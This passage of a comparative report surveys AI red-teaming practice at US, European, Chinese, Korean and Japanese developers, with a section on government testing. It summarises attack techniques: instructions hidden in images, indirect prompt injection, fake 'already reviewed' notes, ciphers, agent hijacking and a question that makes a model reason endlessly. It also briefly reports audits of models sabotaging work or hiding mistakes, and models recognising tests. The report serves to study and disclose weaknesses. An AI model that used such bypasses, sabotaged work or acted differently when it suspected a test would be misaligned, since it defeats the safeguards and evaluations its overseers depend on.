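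He objected mainly to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge. "The time for trial and error is over", he wrote, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He thought the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. He called his colleagues smart people who try to make good choices, and did not accuse them of bad faith.

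Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation. In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Constantin (2026) summarises this as layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The company also said it was tightening security in research, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring.

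The record gives each side some support. OpenAI paused training twice that late summer and autumn, but both pauses followed a failure, which is trial and error, although with a quick response. Constantin reports that OpenAI also shelved the launch of a new Astra model in the same week as Robinson's essay, after the model failed the company's own safety tests. This is better evidence for the company, because a test stopped the release before the public was exposed to the model.

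Robinson's position gave him an unusually good view of how test results became public reports. But his essay is one person's judgement, and the news accounts describe no particular launch that went ahead against a red team's advice. The two sides are also closer on remedies than their tone suggests, since OpenAI had endorsed safety cases five days before the essay appeared. They disagree mainly about whether development should continue at its present speed while the company learns to write safety cases.

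### Microsoft's hundred products

Microsoft builds some models itself, but many of its products run on other companies' models. Its red team therefore spends much of its time testing the software around a model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 80 operations up to October 2024. About a quarter of the products tested were models, and the rest were applications, plug-ins and Microsoft's Copilot assistants.

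Microsoft's team describes each finding in terms of the system, the person using it, the methods, the weakness and the effect. That person may be an attacker or an ordinary user who means no harm, so Microsoft's working definition of red teaming is wider than the Japanese one, which requires an attacker.

Two of its case studies show the range of problems that red teams look for. In one, testers checked how a chatbot responds to someone in emotional distress. Such a user isn't attacking the system, but a careless answer could do serious harm. In the other, the team examined an application that used AI to process videos. It found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, which would have let an attacker use a specially made file to reach Microsoft's internal systems. A team that knew only about language models would probably have missed this flaw. The remedy was a software update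 and better isolation.

Another of the eight lessons is that attackers seldom need advanced mathematics. Researchers often calculate the exact change to an input that will confuse a model, which requires access to the model's inner workings. Microsoft's testers instead put forbidden instructions in a picture and got past an image-reading model that refused the same request as text. This supports hiring testers with varied experience, since people without specialist training may find flaws that specialists overlook.

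Microsoft uses its free tool PyRIT to generate and score large numbers of attacks. Its red team says people are still essential for judging answers about medicine or weapons, recognising what would be offensive in another culture, and deciding whether a reply to a distressed person is kind as well as correct.

The paper doesn't give the number of testers, the hours per product or the share of findings that Microsoft fixed. It also says little about who can delay a launch. Its examples are plausible and often technically specific, but Microsoft chose them, so they can't show how often its red team changes a product.

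In July 2026 Microsoft added a programme for outsiders, the External Red Team Alliance. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes it as a worldwide partnership with universities, researchers and regional experts, who are meant to help the company identify new risks and improve its tests. A regional expert could notice, for instance, that a chatbot refuses a request in English but answers it in Tamil. University laboratories can also spend a year on a problem that a product team would soon drop. It is too early to say whether the alliance has changed any products.

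### Anthropic's attacks on one safeguard

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic published unusually detailed figures from tests of a single defence. The classifiers are filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

The company invited outsiders to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method to make the model answer all ten forbidden questions. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying over two months, and none succeeded. But the filters refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power to be practical.

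Anthropic then built a lighter version of the classifiers and tested it with 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points, but the system needed about 24% more computation.

In February 2025 Anthropic put a demonstration online and invited anyone to try to break it. In about a week, 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with the system. Four passed all eight levels of the challenge, including one who had found a universal jailbreak, and the company paid out $55,000.

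The earlier 3,000 hours of testing were on a stricter system, so the public result does not contradict the earlier one. The figures are more informative than most because Anthropic reported the effort, the failures and the drawbacks for ordinary users. Anthropic had a commercial reason to present the defence well, but the contest was public and the company paid people who broke the defence.

The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* governs release decisions. In the 2025 versions, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's safeguards are adequate for its capabilities. The officer has real authority but shares it with the chief executive, who has the most to gain from a launch. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, receive the reports. Staff can report possible breaches anonymously.

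Anthropic applied the policy in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against helping people build weapons. The company could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, although it had not established that it was. Requiring protections at that point is sensible when test results are uncertain, because a red team doesn't have to prove the danger first.

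By 2026 the company was also publishing extensive audits of its models' conduct, such as whether they would sabotage work or hide a mistake. These results are harder to interpret than jailbreak results because the models often identify the situation as a possible test.

### Google DeepMind's held-back questions

Google DeepMind is based in London and belongs to the American company Google. Its model cards describe two kinds of internal safety test. The team building a model runs the first kind throughout development and uses the results to improve the model. Employees outside that team run the second kind, which Google calls assurance evaluations. These employees tell the developers roughly what went wrong but keep the test questions secret.

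This rule prevents developers from training a model to pass the exact test used to evaluate it. It also gives the testers some independence without the company having to hire outsiders. The company's Responsibility and Safety Council reviews the results before release. The model cards seldom explain how the council reached a decision or whether it delayed one.

External groups also test Google's models. For Gemini 1.5 in 2024, they had black-box access for "a number of weeks" through a chat window and a programming interface. They could turn the safety filters down or off, and they designed their own tests, which reduced Google's influence over what they looked for. When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said the groups with early access included the British AI Security Institute, and those that had made independent assessments included Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode.

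Google has also published research on attacks like the one using the staff handbook, in which instructions are planted in text the model reads. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe automated attackers that use such instructions to try to make Gemini leak someone's private information. After each failure, the attacker revises its text and tries again.

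Several defences worked well against a fixed set of attacks but much less well against attacks adapted to get around them. Google therefore trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of successful attacks, which made it more resistant but not immune. The defences' weakness against adapted attacks is another reason to reword attacks when retesting a fix.

Companies have sometimes published safety information only after releasing a model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the first model card for it about three weeks later. Google described the early release as experimental, but users could already give the model real work, so they needed the safety information at least as much as later customers did.

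### What government testers found

Tests by government institutes provide some of the best evidence that red teaming leads to changes, because both the companies and the testers have described parts of the work. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of tests by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The American testers examined ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, and found two new security flaws. Combined with a way of hijacking the agent, these could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using in a session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

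The testers needed skills from more than one discipline, because they used ordinary software flaws to get past some defences and manipulated the model to get past others. OpenAI's engineers had at first thought the software flaws were useless to an attacker because of the other protections around them.

The British team attacked the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave the team models that did not refuse requests, unreleased versions of the safeguards, and access to the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. The team submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to engineering fixes and others to further training of the filters.

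Anthropic gave both governments similar access to its constitutional classifiers. Testers got past an early version by adding notes that falsely claimed a human had already reviewed the request. They also hid harmful requests in ciphers. One universal jailbreak was serious enough that Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards instead of patching the individual flaw.

These cases suggest that extra access is worth the trouble. When the public chatbot refuses a request, an outsider sees only the refusal and has to guess which layer produced it. A tester who can see the filter's score can tell whether a new wording came closer to getting through. Real attackers normally lack that information, but they may have more time and can share what they learn.

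The institutes also publish some results themselves, including those of the British tests for sabotage by Claude models. But the institutes can't stop a company from releasing a model, and the companies usually decide what access to give them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published a full list of findings with the date each was fixed, and OpenAI's own statement is the only evidence for the one-day fix.

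### Mistral and Black Forest Labs

Independent European developers have published much less. When Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, it said the model had no moderation mechanisms. It has since offered customers a separate filter for harmful content. But its model announcements focus on performance and price, and give little information about red teams, the hours they worked or release decisions.

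Anyone can download many of Mistral's models, so outsiders have tested them. In May 2025 Enkrypt AI, an American security company, reported that 68% of its harmful prompts succeeded against two Mistral models that read images. It also found these models 60 times more likely than OpenAI's GPT-4o to produce text about the sexual exploitation of children. Enkrypt sells protection against such failures and chose the prompts, so its figures are weak evidence of how often the models fail in ordinary use, but the successful prompts show that the safeguards had serious gaps. Mistral replied that it had no tolerance for material about child sexual exploitation and was working on the problem with Thorn, a child-protection charity.

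Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes image generators, had outside testers examine 21 versions of FLUX.1 Kontext during development, according to its 2025 model card. The testers tried to produce sexual images of children and intimate images of people who had not consented. The company then judged the models resistant enough to release, but it did not publish the success rates behind that judgement.

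Companies that release downloadable models, such as Mistral, have a particular reason to test them first, because they can't recall a model from computers they don't control. OpenAI, by contrast, can quickly change a filter on its hosted models. Users can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards by training it further, so a red team should test the model after trying to remove them, as well as the released version.

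Mistral has signed the EU's code, so the AI Office should receive a fuller account of the company's testing for any model the code covers, even if the public does not.

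## Red teaming at Chinese, South Korean and Japanese companies, and how practice compares

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, let anyone download many of their models, so outsiders can test how the models behave under attack. Finding out what the companies tested before release is much harder. The table covers five Chinese developers, using the same seven questions as for the American and European ones. "Unclear" means that there isn't enough public information to answer the question, and the company may do the work without describing it.

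| Question | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Tencent | ByteDance | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Staff; outsiders after release | Staff; outsiders after release | Staff, including a security laboratory | A safety department in its research unit | Staff; British and American institutes |
| At what stage? | Finished model | Finished model | Unclear | Planned from training to use | Before publishing the weights |
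| With what access? | With and without the service's filter | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Versions with and without hacking data |
| For how long? | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| On which risks? | Harmful content, jailbreaks | Harmful content | Software flaws, jailbreaks | Agents, weapons, misuse | Hacking |
| Who receives the results? | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Department answers to the head of research | Unclear |
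| What is public? | A safety report on R1 | Some test results; free filters | A free red-teaming tool | The department's duties | Hacking scores |

### DeepSeek's safety report

DeepSeek's first paper on its reasoning model R1, published in January 2025, had no safety report. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that September, with a safety report in the supplementary material. The expanded *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares the model with competitors on six public safety benchmarks, and also covers DeepSeek's own test questions, several languages and jailbreaks.

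DeepSeek gives R1's results with and without the filter used in its official service. The filter sends the user's question, R1's answer and a list of safety standards to a language model to identify which standard the answer breaks. The first standard includes a warning that role-play or leading questions may have manipulated R1. A harmful answer counts as a violation even with a disclaimer.

People who download R1 have no such filter unless they build one, so the results without it are the relevant ones for them. The results with it allow a fairer comparison with competitors, whose scores include their own filters.

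Outsiders had published worrying results much earlier. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) cites a test in which R1 failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts from a public benchmark. That result suggests a true attack success rate of at least 94% for similar prompts.

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the standard benchmarks for DeepSeek's newer V4 models cover knowledge, reasoning, long documents and agent work. None of them tests safeguards. DeepSeek may still have run safety tests, and Chinese law requires some before a public chatbot launches.

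The V4 paper also describes a platform that DeepSeek built for training and evaluating agents. It runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once and records every command an agent gives. A red team could use these records to replay a session in which an agent misbehaved.

### Moonshot's less capable hacker

In July 2026 the British and American government institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). One test measured whether models could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

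Moonshot may not deserve credit for K3's weakness at hacking, which could be a side effect of Anthropic's safeguards. The Decoder suggests that K3 may have learned largely from the answers of Anthropic's Claude, whose filters block advanced hacking requests. The US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of copying a Claude model in this way.

Moonshot deliberately limited the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed hacking-related data from the model's training but kept general programming skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking benchmark, while a similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5%. Moonshot published these figures on 24 October, before its planned release of the weights by 4 November.

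Comparing two similar versions is a good way to measure the restriction's effect. If the score is the share of tasks solved, the restricted model failed twice as many tasks as the other version. It still did better than its predecessor, so the restriction slowed the growth in hacking ability but did not reverse it.

This was a dangerous-capability evaluation. A red team would next train the downloaded model on hacking data, as a determined attacker probably would, and see how easily it regained the lost ability.

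### Tools from Alibaba and Tencent

Alibaba's 2024 technical report on Qwen2 compared how often its model and two foreign ones gave harmful answers about subjects such as fraud and privacy. In September 2025 the company released Qwen3Guard, a set of free filters that cover 119 languages. They label text as safe, unsafe or controversial, so each company that uses them can decide how to treat the controversial text.

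Tencent's Zhuque Lab, a security research team, publishes AI-Infra-Guard, a free red-teaming platform that the company with the document chatbot could already use. The platform looks for known flaws in the software around a model, checks the tools that agents connect to, and tries jailbreaks.

The tool is good evidence that Tencent employs people who know how to attack AI systems, but it doesn't show how hard they attack Tencent's own Hunyuan models or whether their findings ever delay a launch.

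### ByteDance's new safety department

On 13 October 2026, news came out that Seed, ByteDance's AI research unit, was setting up a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险* (杨, 2026) describes it as the first separate safety and alignment department at a Chinese frontier laboratory. Until then, most Chinese model teams had left such work to company-wide compliance systems.

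The new AI risk unit at ByteDance's Seed will write rules for models' behaviour, test the models and monitor risks. Its priorities include agents and the danger that models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that ByteDance also wants the unit to work more openly with outside evaluators. The unit is recruiting ten researchers, and its work will include automated vulnerability testing, according to *TikTok Owner ByteDance Launches Global Hiring Drive for AI Safety Experts* (Tech Times UK, 2026).

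According to 郑's *字节Seed单设安全部门*, ByteDance has not disclosed whether Seed's safety department takes part in release reviews, can demand more tests or can suspend a feature. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had 382 million active users in June, so many people would be affected if nobody could hold back a faulty version.

The department's head, Yan Lin, reports to Wu Yonghui, who runs Seed. Yan may therefore have to ask Wu to delay Wu's own models. The EU's code avoids this problem by keeping the executive who monitors risk out of research and product development.

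In August, ByteDance reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety, at the same rank as Seed, according to TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026). The department could act as another check by reviewing Seed's tests from outside Seed, if ByteDance gave it that job.

### The promises of 17 companies

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed safety commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with the state-linked institute CAICT. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, also names Tencent.

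The companies promised to fund dedicated safety teams and to test their models rigorously, for example by red teaming. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, points out that the wording resembles that of the commitments that mostly Western companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

Under an expanded version from July 2025, each company should name someone responsible for safety, set its own limits for acceptable risk, and have specialists red team every model before releasing or updating it. The text also covers misuse in high-risk fields. But it doesn't set a minimum number of testers or a minimum length for tests, and the testers can all be employees who report to the product manager. It also doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release.

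The Seoul commitments include both internal and external red teaming, and they allow companies to withhold information that is commercially sensitive or would increase risk (Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). They also put more emphasis on defining when a risk becomes too high. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed them in 2024, and MLex (2025) reports that MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025.

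A mention of outside testers may not mean much without details. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework only 10% for third-party checks of its safeguards. The developer wrote that outside experts would supplement its internal red teams, but didn't explain what methods these experts would use or what expertise they needed.

CAICT asked the Chinese signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments, including how they organised their safety teams and which test datasets they used. What became public is disputed. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* asks whether China's national safety efforts are "mostly talk". A reader's comment on the AI Frontiers newsletter says that DeepSeek and other large companies described their progress on a CAICT web page in July 2025. This is weak evidence, but the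 comment gives the page's address, so readers can check it.

Companies that sell shares have another reason to describe their risks, because investors can sue over misleading listing documents. Z.ai and MiniMax discussed safety in theirs, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25*. The legal risk makes these documents more reliable than a voluntary pledge, though they are unlikely to include red-team results. *AI Safety in China* also reports that a further 13 Chinese companies have signed separate commitments on agent safety.

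### How CAICT tests models

The 15 coding models that CAICT assessed in July 2025 were all open-source, so the institute could test them without special access. Nine came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. The testers asked the models to write code from a description, rewrite existing code, and explain code in words.

Writing new code was the most dangerous task. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, and 9.5% of the outputs could cause real harm without changes. If attempts were independent, someone with three tries would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced attack prompts, and resisted malicious rewriting tasks 53.7% of the time.

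These figures are more useful than the overall risk ratings, because they show which kind of request gets past the safeguards.

CAICT has also worked with the financial technology company Ant Group to test R1. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that the model's reasoning touched on sensitive subjects in 6% of cases. A filter that checks only the final answer would miss this. Researchers at Peking University found that a short question about the distance between two paths in a tree made R1 reason without stopping. An attacker could use such questions to tie up a company's computers.

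The 2026 programme is broader and includes tests of smartphones, development platforms and agents, with testing in June and July. Because registration is voluntary, companies that expect to do badly can stay away. CAICT's close work with the industry alliance helps it recruit participants, but also makes it depend on the goodwill of the companies it tests.

### Whether Chinese companies treat safety as compliance

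*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), published by the Asia Society, an American non-profit organisation, gives observations from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. It reports that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as "a compliance obligation rather than an independent research priority". Developers follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. Several people at the conference argued that American limits on chip exports leave laboratories with less computing power for tests.

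This account is based on conversations, and people who want more chips have a reason to blame the shortage for weak testing. But it is consistent with the report that most safety work was part of compliance systems before ByteDance's change.

Paul Triolo, writing in the same publication, says China's AI safety community has grown quickly. The Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of benchmarks, and its director presented a plan to test models and agents continuously during development. Triolo thinks the laboratory now treats safety as an engineering problem. But it also builds its own models, and there is little public evidence that it can demand access to a competitor's model before release. Its work shows that China has skilled evaluators, but not that companies use them.

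Moonshot's restrictions and ByteDance's new department are better evidence against the compliance explanation, because both address risks that China's content tests largely ignore. Both steps came three months after the conference. Compliance may still have played a part, though. A week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware, according to AsiaOne, so releasing a model that was worse at hacking also carried less regulatory risk.

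The Asia Society's description was probably fair for most companies in July. It now fits ByteDance and Moonshot less well, but neither company has shown that its safety staff can delay a model.

### South Korea's published rules and public contest

Naver, which develops the HyperCLOVA X models, published an AI Safety Framework in June 2024 that covers misuse and the loss of human control. The company promised to evaluate its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their capabilities grow sixfold. The fixed interval is the stronger rule because Naver decides how to measure a sixfold increase.

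Under the framework, a group called the Future AI Center discusses possible risks with teams across the company. A risk-management working group then decides which problems to take to the board, and the board makes the final decision. None of the five Chinese companies has described a process this clear. Its weak point is that the board never sees a problem the working group decides not to raise.

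Naver's technical report on HyperCLOVA X, also from 2024, describes how red teaming supplied questions for safety training. Other South Korean companies have concentrated on risks and language specific to the country. LG AI Research's list of risks for its K-EXAONE model includes sensitive Korean subjects. Kakao released free Korean-language filters in 2025, one of which detects prompt attacks.

In April 2024 South Korea's science ministry also held a contest in Seoul where the public red-teamed domestic models from Naver, SK Telecom, Upstage and 42Maru. Such a contest can find failures in everyday Korean that employees miss, but it could not replace Naver's quarterly evaluations.

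### Japan's hired testers

Some Japanese companies that build products on other firms' models hire security companies to test those products. In December 2023, NRI SecureTechnologies began selling AI Red Team, a service that tests both the language model and the system around it. The client receives the report and usually has no reason to publish it.

NTT, the Japanese developer of the tsuzumi models, adopted a group-wide AI charter in 2024 and appointed executives to oversee AI. These steps establish who is responsible in general but reveal little about how red-team findings reach those executives. Preferred Networks, another Japanese developer, published a 2024 report on PLaMo-100B that deals mainly with training and Japanese-language performance.

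The Japan AI Safety Institute's report on its own exercise is more detailed than these company accounts. A company could publish a similar report with the prompts removed, but the institute had less to lose by publishing because it wasn't selling the chatbot.

In late 2024 testers from Japan, South Korea, China and six other Asian countries took part in a red-teaming challenge organised by Singapore. They tested models from Anthropic, Meta, Cohere and AI Singapore for cultural bias, in English and in their own languages. The event therefore examined how foreign models handle Japanese and Korean, but did not test models from NTT or Naver.

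### The jurisdictions side by side

The table describes companies' published practice. The European column covers Mistral and Black Forest Labs, because Google DeepMind belongs to an American company.

| Question | United States | Europe | China | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Staff, paid outsiders, governments | Outside testers at Black Forest Labs; unclear at Mistral | Staff; CAICT and researchers | Staff; the public in one contest | Staff or hired security firms |
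| At what stage? | From early versions to released products | During development at Black Forest Labs | Before launch; outsiders mostly after release | Every three months for Naver's most capable systems | Unclear for most developers |
| With what access? | From public chatbots to models without safeguards | Unclear | Outsiders can download many models | Public testers used black-box access | Varies by contract |
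| For how long? | Figures for some exercises | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Varies by contract |
| On which risks? | Weapons, hacking, misconduct, harmful content | Sexual images at Black Forest Labs | Banned content; increasingly hacking and agents | Misuse, loss of control, local harms | Leaks, prompt injection, harmful content |
| Who receives the results? | Senior leaders, sometimes a board | The AI Office, for models the EU code covers | Regulators receive the required assessments | The board at Naver; the science minister under the law | The client or system manager |
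| What is public? | System cards and some failure rates | Short model cards | Some scores and tools; anonymised CAICT results | Naver's framework and technical reports | Charters and technical reports |

A company's home country does not reliably indicate how much it does on safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave nine developers US-style letter grades. Anthropic came first with C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with C. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received D−. DeepSeek, also Chinese, failed, as did the American company xAI and the French company Mistral, which had the lowest score.

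Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better than Meta on current harms. They did much worse on governance and information sharing. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. Part of its index rewards publication, so a low grade may mean that a company tests little or that it publishes little.

### Why companies test differently

Chinese companies need to know whether a chatbot will say something the state forbids. For *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), China Media Project asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. China's official sample red-teaming questions place that subject under "undermining national unity". A Chinese tester might fail a model for answering helpfully, and an American tester might fail it for refusing.

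Researchers have used the same official rules to build attacks. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) describes a set of 3,100 questions in 31 categories, in Chinese and English, and a red-teaming version that adds common jailbreaks. CAICT says that Chinese tests concentrate on domestic laws and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks. Attack success rates from different countries can be compared only if the same answers count as failures in each.

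**Language.** Content rules also make some models behave differently in different languages. NIST reported that American government testers found Kimi K2 Thinking censored its answers heavily in Chinese but much less in English, Spanish and Arabic. A company that tests only in the language its regulator reads could easily miss this difference. South Korean and Japanese developers risk testing too little in the languages their customers use, because most public attack prompts are in English.

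**Open weights.** A company can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, and some companies now release models in stages. Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages.

The Chinese government may soon require models to be checked before publication. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect it to let companies publish basic models freely, to review frontier models before they are published, and to keep the most sensitive ones inside China. A security review might catch a model that is too good at hacking, but it could also give companies another official test to train for.

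A company with limited staff can reasonably start with the tests the law requires, which cover systemic risks in the EU and mostly banned content in China. Legal duties don't fully explain how practice differs, though, since American companies did most of their red teaming before any state required them to publish a safety framework.

Chinese developers have less access to the best chips, and running a large model against thousands of attacks uses computing power that could train or serve another model. The shortage is a better reason for running fewer automated tests than for leaving the safety department's powers unclear, since deciding who can stop a release takes no computing power. Trying a prompt injection by hand also takes very little.

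American developers now usually publish a system card with a major model, so customers and journalists notice when one is missing. Chinese developers more often publish technical papers, and they largely decide what to include. DeepSeek's safety report on R1 appeared in the version of the paper that went through a journal's review, which suggests that outside expectations can change what developers disclose.

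### Where practice is ahead of the guidance, and where it is behind

Japanese security firms were selling red-team tests before the government published its first guide to them. NRI SecureTechnologies started at least nine months earlier. The guide now recommends more than most companies publicly report doing, though security firms may do all of it for private clients.

Naver published its framework, which covers frontier risks and the board's role, 19 months before South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect. The Act now also covers risk management for the largest systems. Public evidence is weakest on whether Naver has kept to its three-month evaluation schedule and on what the evaluations found.

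In China, Moonshot and ByteDance do more about hacking and weapons than the compulsory content tests require. The voluntary commitments go further and include a red-team test before every release. The internet regulator's technical centre has warned that regular professional testing is still missing. Because that warning came from inside the regulatory system, it is stronger evidence of a gap than the absence of published reports.

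American companies go well beyond NIST's general advice when they pay outsiders to break a filter or when they give government testers a model without safeguards. They have been slower to apply the same care inside the company. OpenAI, for example, was late to add a review before staff use a model.

European practice is harder to judge. The EU's code requires more than Mistral has publicly described doing, especially on outside evaluators and on who oversees risk, but Mistral may meet those requirements in documents that only the AI Office sees.
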